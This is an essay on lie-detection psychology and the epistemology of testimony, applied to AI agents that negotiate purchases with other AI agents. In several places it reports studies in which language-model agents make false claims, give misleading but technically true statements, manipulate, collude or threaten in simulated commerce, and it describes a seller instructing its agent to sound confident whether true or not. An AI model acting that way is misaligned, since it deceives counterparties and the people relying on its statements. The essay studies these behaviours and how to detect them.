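# Deception detection research and epistemic vigilance as guides for how AI agents trust one another

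## How lie detection is tested, and what an AI agent has to judge

Deception detection research is the study of how well people distinguish lies from truths, and what they rely on to do so. Psychologists and communication researchers have run experiments on this since the 1940s, and philosophers who ask when a listener is justified in believing a speaker have drawn on the results. People and companies have now begun to use AI agents, programs built on large language models, to buy, sell and negotiate for them, and these agents have to decide which of the other side's claims to act on.

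Suppose an AI agent is buying a used machine for a small workshop, which is its principal (the person or firm an agent acts for). It negotiates by text message with the seller's agent. The seller's agent is its counterpart agent, meaning an AI agent that acts for another party whose interests may differ from the principal's. The seller's agent writes that a mechanic serviced the machine in March, that another buyer has offered 900, and that the seller is a certified dealer. Each claim raises the price the workshop will pay if the buyer's agent accepts it. So far, the buyer's agent has seen no service record, rival bid or certificate.

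### Lies, misleading truths and mistakes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that this person believe it. Because the definition depends on what the speaker believes, a seller who repeats a wrong service date in good faith is not lying. But a seller who invents a rival bid of 900 is lying, even if there happens to be a real bid of 900 unread in the inbox.

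A speaker can also deceive with a true statement. In the Encyclopedia's example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night. Philosophers call this a palter. Some writers also use "lie" for palters and even deliberate silence, but the narrower usage is more helpful to a buyer because false statements and misleading true ones need different checks.

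| Claim | Lie | Misleading truth | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanic serviced the machine in March | The seller's file shows no service at all | The mechanic came in March and advised repairs that nobody made | The workshop billed for a service it never did, and the agent relies on the invoice |
| Another buyer has offered 900 | There is no other buyer | The other buyer offered 900 and then withdrew | The agent misread an offer for a different machine |
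| The seller is a certified dealer | The seller never held a certificate | The certificate covers a different class of machine | The certificate lapsed last month and the agent's file is out of date |

The philosophers' definition fits AI agents badly because it requires a belief, an intention, and an addressee whom the speaker takes to be a person. Under a strict reading, no message from one program to another is a lie, although the seller may still lie to the buyer through the two programs, as a customer can lie to a bank through a cash machine. Language model researchers use tests that an observer can apply from outside. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts a model's output as deceptive if it meets two conditions: it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model from its training data or context, and it would serve the goals in the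 model's instructions if a credulous, rational recipient acted on it. By that test, the claim of a rival bid is deceptive if the seller's agent has a file that lists no other buyer, whether or not the agent has beliefs.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) applies a similar rule to bargaining games between models. A judge model marks a message as a falsehood only if the player makes a flat first-person claim that contradicts their private facts or the earlier transcript. Inventing a competing buyer is a listed example. Hedged and subjective claims do not count.

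Counting only false statements as deception gives clear labels but misses a good deal. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had pairs of agents haggle over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. In some rounds, one agent knew both sides' price limits and the other knew only its own. A judge model scored the informed agent's honesty about its own limit from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true claims, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. In these rounds, all five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, and they rarely lied outright. The researchers add that words like "lying" are metaphors when applied to models. If those scores are any guide, a buyer's agent that checks only whether statements are false will miss much of what misleads it.

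Misleading truths are also harder to label than lies. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) had three judge models from different companies classify emails between trading agents. A shared program checked factual claims against the simulator's logs, so the judges had little room to disagree about falsity once they had picked out the same claim. Their differences of interpretation clustered in "manipulation", the category that includes misleading framing. Silence is even harder to label. Under the coding rule in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), withholding information counts as deceptive only if evidence supports an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression, and the agent on the other side seldom has that evidence.

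### Honesty and competence

In testimony, a speaker is honest if their statements match their beliefs, and competent on a subject if those beliefs match the facts. The buyer's agent needs a seller who is both, because an honest seller with bad records is no more reliable about the service history than a dishonest seller with good ones.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured this distinction in language models in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and took its consistent answer as its belief. They then put the model in a situation that rewarded a false answer, such as writing a press statement, and recorded what it stated. They scored honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, and accuracy, which corresponds to competence, by comparing the belief with the truth. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power spent on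 training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Those models are old now and their scores are out of date, but the reason for keeping two scores still holds, because a counterpart that knows a great deal may still misstate it.

Sperber and colleagues (2010) argue that the major problem with what other people tell us is their interests and honesty, not their competence. It's not obvious that the same is true of AI agents. Li and colleagues studied 2,583 emails from a simulation in which models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a year. About one email in eight was "misaligned", a label that covers false factual claims, manipulation, collusion and threats. False factual claims made up about 65% of the misaligned emails. But when the main judge model read summaries of the senders' reasoning, it confirmed an intent to mislead in none of 131 emails with false claims.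 The other two judge models found it in 4 of 127 and 5 of 105.

Many of the false claims concerned payments. The senders could have checked all 137 of these against a bank ledger, and in 73% of cases the sender had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. Li and colleagues conclude that the evidence neither establishes nor excludes intent. The errors look like bad bookkeeping, but the summaries omit much of a model's reasoning, and in 69 emails that had raised no flag, the reasoning showed knowing misrepresentation.

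They had the logs and the reasoning summaries. The buyer's agent has only the message, so it often won't be able to tell a lie from a mistake. The difference still affects what it should do next. Asking the seller's agent to recheck its records may correct a mistake but will do little about a lie. A mistake can also hurt the seller, for example if the file dates a May service to March, whereas a lie told to get a better price should favour whoever tells it.

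### The standard experiment

Most of what psychologists know about catching lies comes from one experimental design, which Graham describes for philosophers in *Deception detection research*. One group, the senders, make statements, typically half true and half lies, and the experimenters know which are which. A second group, the judges, read, hear or watch the statements and classify each as honest or deceptive. The experimenters tell the judges that some statements are lies but not how many. The statements' topics range from opinions and films to mock crimes. Some experimenters instruct senders to lie, others pay them for lying successfully, and a few studies use footage of real police interrogations.

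*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) is the meta-analysis behind the often-cited finding that people correctly classify 54% of statements as lies or truths. In the typical study it covers, 41 judges each classified 16 statements of about 52 seconds, one from each of 16 senders.

*The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* (Levine, Daiku and Masip, 2022) reanalysed a large lie-detection experiment. Fifty people each answered eight short questions, on matters like a favourite holiday destination or their parents' occupation, and lied on four of them. Everyone then judged everyone else's answers, and 55% of the 19,600 judgements were correct. Accuracy varied far more between the people answering, known as senders (a standard deviation of 8 percentage points), than between judges (3 points). Some people are therefore much easier to read than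 others, and a test with only a handful of senders can give an unrepresentative result. Anyone who tests an AI judge on the output of one or two models should expect a similar risk.

The researchers excluded 252 of those judgements because the judge was a friend of the sender and already knew the answer. The design is meant to measure what a judge can learn from the message alone. Bond and DePaulo likewise excluded studies in which judges had training, a polygraph, or a prior acquaintance with the sender. People rarely get their own parents' jobs wrong, so the design also leaves little room for honest error. It therefore tests judgements of honesty with the sender's competence held nearly fixed, and judges cannot take the obvious step of asking for the service record.

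Researchers score lies and truths separately, because a single percentage can hide a judge's tendency to favour one answer. If half the statements are true, someone who calls every statement true gets all of the truths and none of the lies right, and scores 50%. Real judges also favour "true", though less strongly. In the fifty-person experiment, they called 63% of answers true when about half were. This tendency to judge messages true more often than false, whatever their actual truth, is called truth bias. Whether it lowers a judge's accuracy depends on the base rate, the share of messages in a given setting that are false or deceptive. Experimenters had fixed the base rate at 50% for 343 of the 384 groups of judges that Bond and DePaulo analysed, but nobody fixes it for the buyer's agent.

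### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, a statistical framework that psychologists first applied to perception, separates two things that an accuracy percentage combines. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well a judge tells two kinds of case apart. Bias, written c, is the judge's general tendency to favour one answer.

The theory pictures the judge as placing each message on a scale, in this case a scale of how dishonest it seems. Lies land a little higher on average than truths, with a wide overlap. The judge sets a cut-off, the criterion, and calls everything above it a lie. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lie detection among the theory's uses, with lies as the "signal" and truths as the "noise". The hit rate H is then the share of lies that the judge calls lies, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of truths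 that the judge calls lies. The formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 for a proportion of one half, negative for smaller proportions and positive for larger ones.

Take a judge who calls 47% of lies and 39% of truths lies, which is close to the human average in Bond and DePaulo's data. Then z(0.47) is −0.075 and z(0.39) is −0.279, and so:

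d′ = −0.075 − (−0.279) ≈ 0.20

c = −½(−0.075 − 0.279) ≈ 0.18

Lies strike this judge as more dishonest than truths by only a fifth of a standard deviation. The positive c means that the criterion sits above the neutral point, so the judge wants somewhat more than even-handed evidence before calling anything a lie. That is a leaning towards "true". (Bond and DePaulo computed d′ separately for each group of judges and got a mean of 0.24.)

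The sign of c depends on which answer the researcher counts as a hit. If calling a truth true counts as a hit, the same judge has a hit rate of 61% and a false-alarm rate of 53%. Sensitivity stays at 0.20, but c becomes −0.18. Some researchers also drop the minus sign from the formula, which reverses the sign of c again. Readers can interpret the sign of a reported c only if they know which answer counted as a hit and which formula the researcher used.

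A more suspicious judge might call 80% of lies and 74% of truths lies. This judge catches more lies than the trusting judge, who catches 47%, but is no better at telling lies from truths. The judge's d′ is still about 0.20, and only c has changed, to −0.74. On an even mix of lies and truths, the suspicious judge is right 53% of the time and the trusting judge 54%. If only one message in ten is a lie, the suspicious judge is right about 31% of the time and the trusting judge about 60%.

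Bond and DePaulo found that groups of judges who caught more lies tended to recognise fewer truths (a correlation of −0.53). They attributed the differences between human studies largely to where judges set the threshold for calling a statement a lie, rather than to how well they told lies from truths. A designer therefore can't evaluate a claim that an AI agent "detects 80% of lies" without also knowing the agent's false-alarm rate.

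The measure d′ is independent of bias only if the scores for lies and for truths both follow normal curves with equal spread. Judges have to give graded ratings to test this, because plain lie-or-truth verdicts cannot show whether it holds. The formula also gives no finite d′ if an agent flags some lies and never flags a truth, because F is then zero and z(F) is minus infinity. One common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of lies and truths, before calculating the rates.

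### Four views of how listeners decide

Researchers disagree about what a listener does, or ought to do, with a message like the one from the seller's agent.

- Watch for signs: the listener monitors the speaker for lie cues, which are countable behaviours such as gaze aversion or number of details that supposedly differ between lies and truths, and for demeanour, the overall impression of honesty or dishonesty that a speaker gives whether or not the speaker is lying.
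- Believe by default: in the truth-default theory of the communication researcher Timothy Levine, the listener believes passively until a trigger, such as a visible motive to lie or a contradiction with known facts, prompts suspicion.
- Filter constantly: through what Sperber and colleagues call epistemic vigilance, the listener guards against misinformation by assessing both the source and the content of what comes in.
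- Check content against evidence: the listener judges what the message says by its meaning in context, ignores how the speaker delivers it, and looks for corroboration, which is evidence that does not come from the speaker.

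## Watching a speaker for signs of lying

The idea that a listener can catch liars by watching them starts from the claim that liars feel guilty and fear being found out, and that these feelings arouse the body in ways that show. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen called this leakage in 1969. By Bond and DePaulo's account, they expected liars to control the face best, because other people watch it and react to it, and the legs and feet worst. Later theorists gave more weight to the mental effort of making up a story, supporting it with other remarks and suppressing any behaviour that would give it away, while carrying on a conversation.

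Most people seem to believe that lying shows in a speaker's behavior. A team led by Charles Bond surveyed 4,840 people in 75 countries. When asked an open question about how they can tell that someone is lying, 64% said that liars avert their gaze and 28% said that liars are nervous. Graham reports that fewer than 1% mentioned a motive to lie or a later confession. When the team offered a list of possible signs instead, 72% chose averted gaze, and about two-thirds agreed that liars shift their posture, touch and scratch themselves, and talk too much. Hartwig and Bond (2011) report in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* that gaze was the most common answer to the open question in 51 of 58 countries.

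### Fricker's theory of monitoring

The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker has turned this common belief into a theory of when a hearer is justified in believing a speaker. As Graham reconstructs her argument, lying is common, and most liars feel guilty and anxious because they know they are breaking a rule that other people enforce. Those feelings show in their manner. Ordinary hearers can detect these signs without deliberate thought, through a capacity she calls "quasi-perceptual", and form judgments such as "I didn't like the look of him". Without using this capacity, they would form too many false beliefs, so hearers should monitor every speaker, if only passively, and withhold belief when something seems off.

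Fricker also uses this capacity to settle an older dispute with anti-reductionists, who hold that hearers often have no independent reason to trust a speaker and may believe what they hear anyway. Fricker thinks that monitoring the speaker supplies the missing reason. The hearer perceives both what the speaker is asserting and that the speaker is trustworthy on this occasion. Together these perceptions justify the belief, and neither depends on taking the speaker's word for anything.

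Both arguments work only if people can detect lies by watching the speaker. Fricker assumes that they can, and Graham quotes four other philosophers who treat a shifty manner as good evidence of insincerity. One of them calls a convincing lie "a difficult achievement".

### How often judges get it right

The 54% average accuracy in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis comes from 206 documents, dated 1941 to 2005, in which 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 messages. Judges caught 47% of the lies and recognised 61% of the truths.

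People tell lies from truths slightly better than chance, which gives some support to monitoring, but the gain is only four extra correct answers in every hundred. The advantage is fairly reliable, with average accuracy above 50% in more than three-quarters of the groups who gave lie-or-truth verdicts. Bond and DePaulo put it at about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. This measure makes a small gain look respectable because it compares the gain with how much judges vary, and they vary little.

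Researchers have also found few conditions under which judges do much better. Group averages ranged from 31% to 73%, but the extreme results came from small tests. Averages based on thousands of judgements were close to 54%. After allowing for sampling error, Bond and DePaulo put the true standard deviation between studies at only 4.5 percentage points. In 20 comparisons on the same messages, people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges and auditors, did no better than others. Judges did a little better when the sender had no time to prepare, and scored 56% rather than 52% when they had already seen something of the sender. Judges also can't tell when to trust their own verdicts. Graham cites an earlier review, covering 2,972 judges, that found no correlation between confidence and accuracy.

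The results for different media fit poorly with the leakage theory. Judges scored 50.5% with silent video, about the same as guessing, 53% with sound alone, and 54% with both. In experiments that compared media directly, judges who read a transcript did better than those who watched silent video and about as well as those who could hear the sender. Seeing only the face or only the body gave no advantage, but just nine groups of judges were shown only the body, so Ekman and Friesen's prediction about legs and feet has had little testing.

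Whatever small signal people pick up, then, seems to come mostly from what they hear or read. A buyer's agent that receives only text from the seller's agent therefore loses little by not seeing a face, though text is not necessarily a good place to look for lies.

### Wrong cues or weak cues

Psychologists have offered two explanations for the poor results. One is that people use the wrong cues. If everyone watches the eyes and the eyes carry no information, then lie detection should improve once people learn what to watch instead. The other is that liars and truth-tellers behave too much alike for any cue to be strong, in which case better instructions can't help much.

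*Cues to Deception*, a 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, gathered 1,338 estimates of 158 cues from 120 studies and found that most cues had little or no connection with lying. Eye contact had none. On average, liars gave fewer details, told slightly less plausible and less logical stories, and had slightly higher voices and wider pupils. Levine, who developed truth-default theory, accepts only pitch and pupil size as probable non-verbal cues. He notes that the pupil result comes from just four studies and that the twelve pitch studies had inconsistent results.

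These findings fit both explanations. People say they look at the eyes, which are a poor guide to lying, but even the better cues are weak. To separate the explanations, researchers have to know which cues judges actually respond to, and people may not be able to report this accurately. Hartwig and Bond therefore relied on judges' verdicts instead of their accounts of how they reached them. From 128 documents in which researchers had recorded both how senders behaved and whether judges thought they were lying, they calculated how strongly each cue correlated with a verdict of "lie". They compared these correlations with the ones for actual lying from DePaulo and colleagues' data. A positive number in the table means that more of the cue goes with lying, or with a verdict of lying.

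| Cue | Correlation with actual lying | Correlation with a verdict of lying |
|---|---|---|
| Eye contact | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Averted gaze | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Nervous appearance | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Voice that sounds uncertain | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| High pitch | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Number of details | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| Plausibility | −0.11 | −0.47 |
| Arm movements | −0.19 | 0.37 |

Judges rely on a speaker's eyes much less than people claim. They respond more to whether the story is plausible and whether the speaker sounds sure of it. An impression of incompetence had the strongest correlation with a verdict of lying, at 0.59. Judges mostly interpret cues in the right direction. Arm movements are an exception, though the figure for actual lying comes from only 52 people. But judges respond too strongly to the cues. Across 57 cues, the average correlation, ignoring the sign, was 0.25 with a verdict of lying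 and 0.09 with actual lying.

Hartwig and Bond then put a number on each explanation, using a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik called the lens model. In this model, a judge never observes the lie itself, only a set of cues that may or may not go with it. The analysis has three parts:

1. Predict from the cues, as well as statistics allow, who is lying. The correlation between prediction and fact shows how much information the cues carry. Across 59 samples it was 0.36.
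2. Predict from the cues who judges will *think* is lying. This correlation shows how consistently judges use the cues. Across 30 samples it was 0.63.
3. Correlate the two sets of predictions. The result, called G, shows how well the judges' use of cues matches the best use of them. If people rely on the wrong cues, G should be low.

If the errors in the two predictions are unrelated, accuracy is the product of the three. Accuracy here is also a correlation, between verdicts and the truth, and Bond and DePaulo's data had already put it at 0.21. Studies did not report G directly, so Hartwig and Bond solved for it:

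G = 0.21 ÷ (0.36 × 0.63) ≈ 0.93

With a value that close to 1, the wrong-cues explanation can account for little of the judges' inaccuracy. If judges matched the best use of the cues perfectly, the same formula gives an accuracy of 0.23 instead of 0.21. If they were also perfectly consistent, accuracy would rise to 0.36, the most the cues allow. For comparison, a review of 249 studies of other kinds of judgement found that cues predicted the facts at 0.80.

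The 0.93 figure assumes that the errors are uncorrelated, which nobody had checked for lie detection. Hartwig and Bond point out that if the errors correlate as much as they do in other fields, G falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. The wrong-cues explanation could then account for a little more of people's inaccuracy, but even at 0.73, perfect matching would raise accuracy only to about 0.27.

In some settings, people do rely on the wrong signs. For 25 groups of senders, researchers had measured how cues correlated both with lying and with observers' verdicts. The two sets of correlations generally agreed, but the agreement ranged from 0.97 down to −0.68. An experiment at the University of Edinburgh seems to fall near the bottom of that range. Players in a game could lie whenever they liked, and researchers coded more than 1,100 of their utterances for 19 possible cues, such as pauses and shifts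 of gaze. Listeners reacted to the familiar signs of lying within a few hundred milliseconds, yet speakers produced those signs more often when telling the truth. An observer therefore can't assume that a cue associated with lying in one setting will be associated with lying in another.

Hartwig and Bond conclude that increasing the differences between liars and truth-tellers would improve lie detection more than teaching people which cues are valid. Consistent with this, Graham reports that training people to watch for valid behavioural cues produces moderate gains at best and leaves them only slightly better than chance.

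### What a cue says about one message

Even if liars give fewer details on average, it doesn't follow that a message with few details is probably a lie. Graham, following Levine, illustrates this with height. Men are taller than women on average, but the taller of two people may still be a woman.

If anything, comparing lie cues to the height difference between men and women makes the cues look more reliable than they are. Average heights differ by nearly two standard deviations, so someone who guessed that the taller of a man and a woman was the man would be right about nine times in ten. The correlation of −0.20 between details and lying corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so someone who guessed that the less detailed of a lie and a truth was the lie would be right about six times in ten. But listeners seldom have a lie and a truth to compare. If half of all messages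 were lies and a listener judged each one by its detail alone, using the best possible cut-off, the listener would be right about 58% of the time.

A lack of detail is even less useful for spotting a lie when lies are rare. Suppose one in ten of the seller's agent's messages is a lie, and its message about the March service contains fewer details than about 84% of true messages do. If detail follows a normal curve with the same spread for lies and truths, the chance that this message is a lie rises from 10% to about 13%. Someone who assesses thousands of messages could make some use of that increase, but it gives the buyer's agent very little reason to treat this message differently from the others.

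### Estimates that may be too high

A rule that was right 58% of the time would still beat the average human judge, but that figure assumes that the published correlations are accurate. In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, Luke (2019) argues that many of the estimated effects may be greatly inflated by publication bias, low statistical power and the small number of estimates behind each one. Luke examined the data behind published deception cues and ran Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer generates many imaginary studies under known conditions to show what the published record would look like.

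Small studies can exaggerate the differences between liars and truth-tellers. With 20 of each, a difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to count as statistically significant. If the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations, most such studies will find nothing, and any that does find a significant difference in the right direction will overstate it at least threefold. Journals prefer significant results, so the overstatements get published and the other results don't. The average for a cue may come down again after many studies, but probably not after only a few.

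DePaulo and colleagues' data are consistent with this argument. In Hartwig and Bond's comparison of cues, seeming uncooperative has one of the stronger correlations with actual lying (0.32), but that figure comes from only three samples and 222 people. The correlation of zero for eye contact comes from 32 samples and about 1,500 people. The figure for seeming uncooperative may be right, but there is too little data behind it to rely on it much yet.

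Combining several weak cues can work well on one set of cases but fail on new ones. The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues studied people who made public appeals, some of whom turned out to be murderers. A raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and tentative phrases such as "maybe" together predicted who was telling the truth with 90% accuracy. These findings did not carry over to new cases when ten Brinke tested them in 2025, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*.

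One likely reason is that a rule fitted to one set of cases also fits coincidences in that set. With dozens of behaviours to choose from, some combination will usually separate the liars from the truth-tellers in a given set of videos, even if it has nothing to do with lying. Anyone who offers an AI agent a detector for deceptive messages should therefore report its accuracy on speakers and situations not used to build it. The same applies to text classifiers and probes of a model's internal states, which may detect differences that human judges can't.

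### Are laboratory lies too harmless?

Much of this evidence comes from students whom an experimenter told to lie to strangers, with nothing to lose. Fricker objects that such experiments reveal little about ordinary life. She argues that a brain in a vat fed only false sensations would get everything wrong by perception, but this doesn't show that perception fails people in normal conditions. The lies that matter are those a speaker tells in bad faith and for personal gain, with guilt and a fear of discovery. On the leakage theory, these are the lies that a speaker's behavior should give away.

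Graham replies that the pooled studies already include many lies of this kind. Some used recordings of police interviews with suspects, including murderers, where later evidence showed who had lied. After Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences, accuracy was 53.3% in studies where senders had a special reason to succeed and 53.4% in studies where they had none. Graham also cites a rare field study of encounters between police and citizens, in which smiling, disrupted speech, averted gaze and hand gestures were useless as signs of involvement in crime.

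Graham doesn't mention one result that supports Fricker. Studies with motivated senders differ from other studies in many ways, so experiments that vary motivation deliberately are a better test. In the 20 such experiments that Bond and DePaulo found, motivated senders' lies were slightly easier to tell from truths, by 0.17 standard deviations. Stakes do seem to produce some leakage, but too little to support the kind of reliable capacity Fricker needs.

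High stakes also affect honest people. In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges believed motivated senders less often than unmotivated ones (53% of messages versus 57%), and the gap was wider on silent video (47% versus 54%). Motivation did not reliably change how honest senders sounded. Graham recalls Desdemona, who is so afraid Othello won't believe her that she looks guilty while telling the truth. A listener who treats fear as a sign of lying will most often wrongly disbelieve honest people when they have a lot to lose.

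### The cheating experiment

To answer the objection, Levine and colleagues designed an experiment that gave people a chance to do something wrong and then let them decide whether to lie about it. Graham describes how it worked.

Students came to a laboratory for what they believed was a federally funded study of teamwork. Each played a difficult trivia game, for five or ten dollars per correct answer, with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. After the second question, someone came in and told the experimenter that there was an emergency at her home and a phone call for her in another part of the building. She ran out, and the student heard three doors close in turn. The partner remarked that the answers seemed to be in a folder in the room, suggested looking, and left the decision to the student. The experimenter later came back and finished the game, and a different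 experimenter then interviewed the student on video and asked, among other things, whether they had cheated.

In the first version, 96 of 126 students did not cheat, and all of them said so. Of the 30 who cheated, 12 confessed and 18 denied it. Nobody had instructed those 18 to lie, and they had good reason to fear discovery because they had taken money dishonestly in a federally funded study. Since no innocent student had confessed, the researchers asked some of the innocent students to go back and record a false confession, and seven agreed.

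Another 127 students watched 27 of the recordings and judged each one. They correctly judged 95% of the honest confessions but only 12% of the false ones. They also correctly judged 56% of the honest denials and 53% of the dishonest ones. Average accuracy across the four kinds was 54%, the same as in decades of research with milder lies.

The confessions and denials need separate readings. Judges believed nearly every confession, true or false. They can hardly have been reading behaviour, since they did so badly on the false ones. The natural explanation is that people rarely admit to cheating they didn't do, so the judges went by what the speaker had said. (The false confessions were few and came at the researchers' request, so the 12% is a rough figure.)

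The denials are the proper test of monitoring, because honest and dishonest students said the same thing and had the same reason to want the interviewer to believe them. Judges called 53% of the dishonest denials lies and 44% of the honest ones, which gives a sensitivity of d′ = z(0.53) − z(0.44) ≈ 0.23, close to Bond and DePaulo's average of 0.24. Judges were therefore about as poor at telling liars from truth-tellers as in earlier studies, even though the cheating and the motive to hide it were real. Levine has since put roughly 500 students through the game, and judges who see only the interviews still score around 54%.

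The signs also failed to carry over in the public appeals ten Brinke studied, where the stakes were extremely high. This is evidence against the objection that they would carry over if the lies concerned something much more serious than cheating at trivia, such as murder.

### Demeanour

While working on these recordings, Levine noticed that judges consistently believed some students and disbelieved others, whether or not the students were lying. This raised the possibility that judges go by a speaker's demeanour rather than the truth of the statement.

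He picked out the students judges usually believed and those they usually doubted, and had new viewers describe how each group behaved. The believable students were confident, friendly and engaged, and gave plausible explanations. The doubted students avoided eye contact, hesitated, fidgeted, seemed tense, changed their manner during the interview, and expressed uncertainty in tone and wording.

Levine then sorted interviews into four groups: honest students who seemed honest, honest students who seemed dishonest, liars who seemed dishonest, and liars who seemed honest. Judges were very accurate when a student's manner matched the facts and very inaccurate when it didn't. If they could sense lying itself, they should have done reasonably well on all four groups. Levine could make the same kind of judge score very high or very low by choosing which interviews to show.

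According to Graham, a few people lie so badly that everyone notices, because they blush, laugh or can't finish the sentence. This helps explain why an experiment with few senders can give a misleading result, and why an average near 54% need not mean that every lie is slightly detectable. If judges caught 16% of lies with certainty and guessed about everything else, they would score 54%. This is only an illustration, since the true mix is unknown, but it fits the large differences between senders better than a faint signal in every lie would.

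Bad liars may also lie less often outside the laboratory, since people who know that others see through them have reason to stay honest. People who seem honest find that lying works. Graham gives the example of Bernie Madoff, whose trustworthy manner fooled professionals for years while he ran a vast investment fraud. Experiments that assign people to lie include bad liars who might otherwise stay honest, so they may make lies look easier to catch than they usually are.

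Several of the features on Levine's list need a face or a voice, but friendliness, confident wording and plausible explanations also appear in text. A business can choose these in advance for an AI agent that negotiates on its behalf. For example, a seller could instruct its agent to sound friendly and confident in every message, true or false. The buyer's agent would learn something about those instructions from the tone, but not whether the machine was serviced in March.

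### What is left of monitoring

Fricker, replying to critics who cited the earlier experiments, questions whether laboratory results apply to ordinary life. She also points to other things that hearers know, such as how likely a claim is in itself, whether the speaker has a good record, and whether the speaker has a reason to lie. A shop assistant who says that a shoe is in stock in a certain size, for example, has no reason to lie.

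Graham agrees that these are good reasons to believe or doubt someone, but he denies that they can serve the purpose Fricker gave to monitoring. She wanted a reason that a hearer can perceive directly, that is always available and that doesn't depend on anyone else's word. Knowledge of a speaker's record or motives often comes from other people, and sometimes a hearer has none. In a 2024 paper, Fricker allows that whether people can monitor speakers reliably is an empirical question. If they can't, she is willing to conclude that they may sometimes be too credulous, but she still holds that justified belief requires reliable monitoring. Graham thinks philosophers should drop this requirement, and he also disputes the premise that lying is common enough to make it necessary.

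The evidence supports Graham about the capacity itself. The experiments are less informative about other evidence a hearer might use, because they were designed to exclude it. Bond and DePaulo point out that judges usually didn't know what the sender stood to gain, and that the senders who lied included people who would normally refuse to. When people describe how they caught someone lying, they seldom mention the person's behaviour at the time, and more often mention physical evidence or a third party.

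## Believing unless something prompts doubt

If people seldom catch lies by watching the speaker, they must believe most of the lies they hear. Levine accepts this but doesn't consider it a failure of judgement. He holds that people believe others by default, that they are usually right to, and that they couldn't communicate at all without occasionally believing a lie.

Levine came to this view slowly, starting with an experiment he ran as a graduate student with Steven McCornack and published in 1990. They warned judges that a speaker might be lying, to see whether the warning would cancel the judges' tendency to believe the speaker. The warning weakened this tendency but didn't remove it. Levine at first attributed the tendency to lazy thinking and blamed it for people's poor lie detection. He later decided that it was useful, and called his theory truth-default theory because "bias" sounded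 like a fault.

### Honest speakers and passive listeners

Levine's theory holds that most people are honest in most of what they communicate, and lie only when the truth gets in the way of something they want. For example, if two sellers both want a good price, and one's machine was serviced in March but the other's wasn't, only the second seller has a reason to lie about it. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, cite earlier research in which people considered deceiving someone only when the truth was a problem for them.

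The other part concerns listeners, who believe messages passively, without considering whether they are honest. This differs from truth bias, a tendency to judge messages honest when asked. People who judge statements in a laboratory already know that some are lies, so they have left the truth-default, yet they usually still lean towards "true".

The 54% figure therefore describes people whom an experimenter has put on alert. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) expects that people without such a prompt will catch almost no lies as they hear them. His favourite evidence is that real participants almost never suspect a research assistant who poses as another participant, like the partner in the cheating experiment. This evidence is telling but hard to quantify, because asking people whether they suspected anything can make them suspicious.

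Levine's case for believing by default is partly practical. In *When to believe lies*, a short essay for general readers, Levine imagines a world in which nobody could take honesty for granted. People would have to assess all the information they received and would get bogged down in uncertainty. The rest of the case is statistical. If most messages are honest, someone who believes them all will mostly be right.

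### What starts suspicion

A trigger is anything that prompts suspicion, or that moves a listener from suspecting a message to considering it deceptive, according to Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*. Levine's 2014 article on the theory names five, which might arise in the sale of the used machine as follows:

- A motive to lie that the listener can see. The claim of a rival bid at 900 would push the price up.
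- A dishonest-seeming demeanour. The seller's agent turns evasive when the service comes up.
- A message that doesn't hang together. The machine had its service on site in March but was in storage abroad until April.
- A conflict with something the listener knows. The mechanic's firm closed in January.
- A warning from a third party. An earlier customer reports that the seller invents bids.

A weak trigger may change nothing. If one trigger, or several together, is strong enough to cross a threshold, the listener stops believing by default, at least for a while, scrutinises the message, and recalls or looks for evidence. If the evidence of deception crosses a second threshold, the listener judges the message deceptive. Otherwise the listener may stay suspicious or return to believing. This can happen long after the message arrived.

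Suspicion alone does not make people better at detecting lies. Levine reports that in experiments, suspicious people catch more lies but also wrongly reject more truths, so their overall accuracy stays about the same. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments* describes a replication in which people who trusted others more also believed more statements, but were no better or worse at telling lies from truths. According to Levine, people judge better when they have something to check the message against. Listeners who judge quickly and intuitively rely mostly on the speaker's demeanour. Deliberating lets them use the content of the message, but only if they know enough about the situation.

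The motive trigger is hard to apply to negotiation because a seller's interest in a high price is visible from the start and is relevant to nearly everything the seller claims. If a visible motive always prompted doubt, no buyer would ever be in the truth-default. But it doesn't seem to, even with politicians. Markowitz and colleagues cite research in which knowing that the speaker was a well-known politician did not lead people to consider whether the statements were true. Whether a buyer starts to doubt a seller therefore depends largely on how strong a trigger must be to prompt doubt. Levine gives no way to measure that threshold, so anyone building a truth-default into a buyer's agent would have to choose one.

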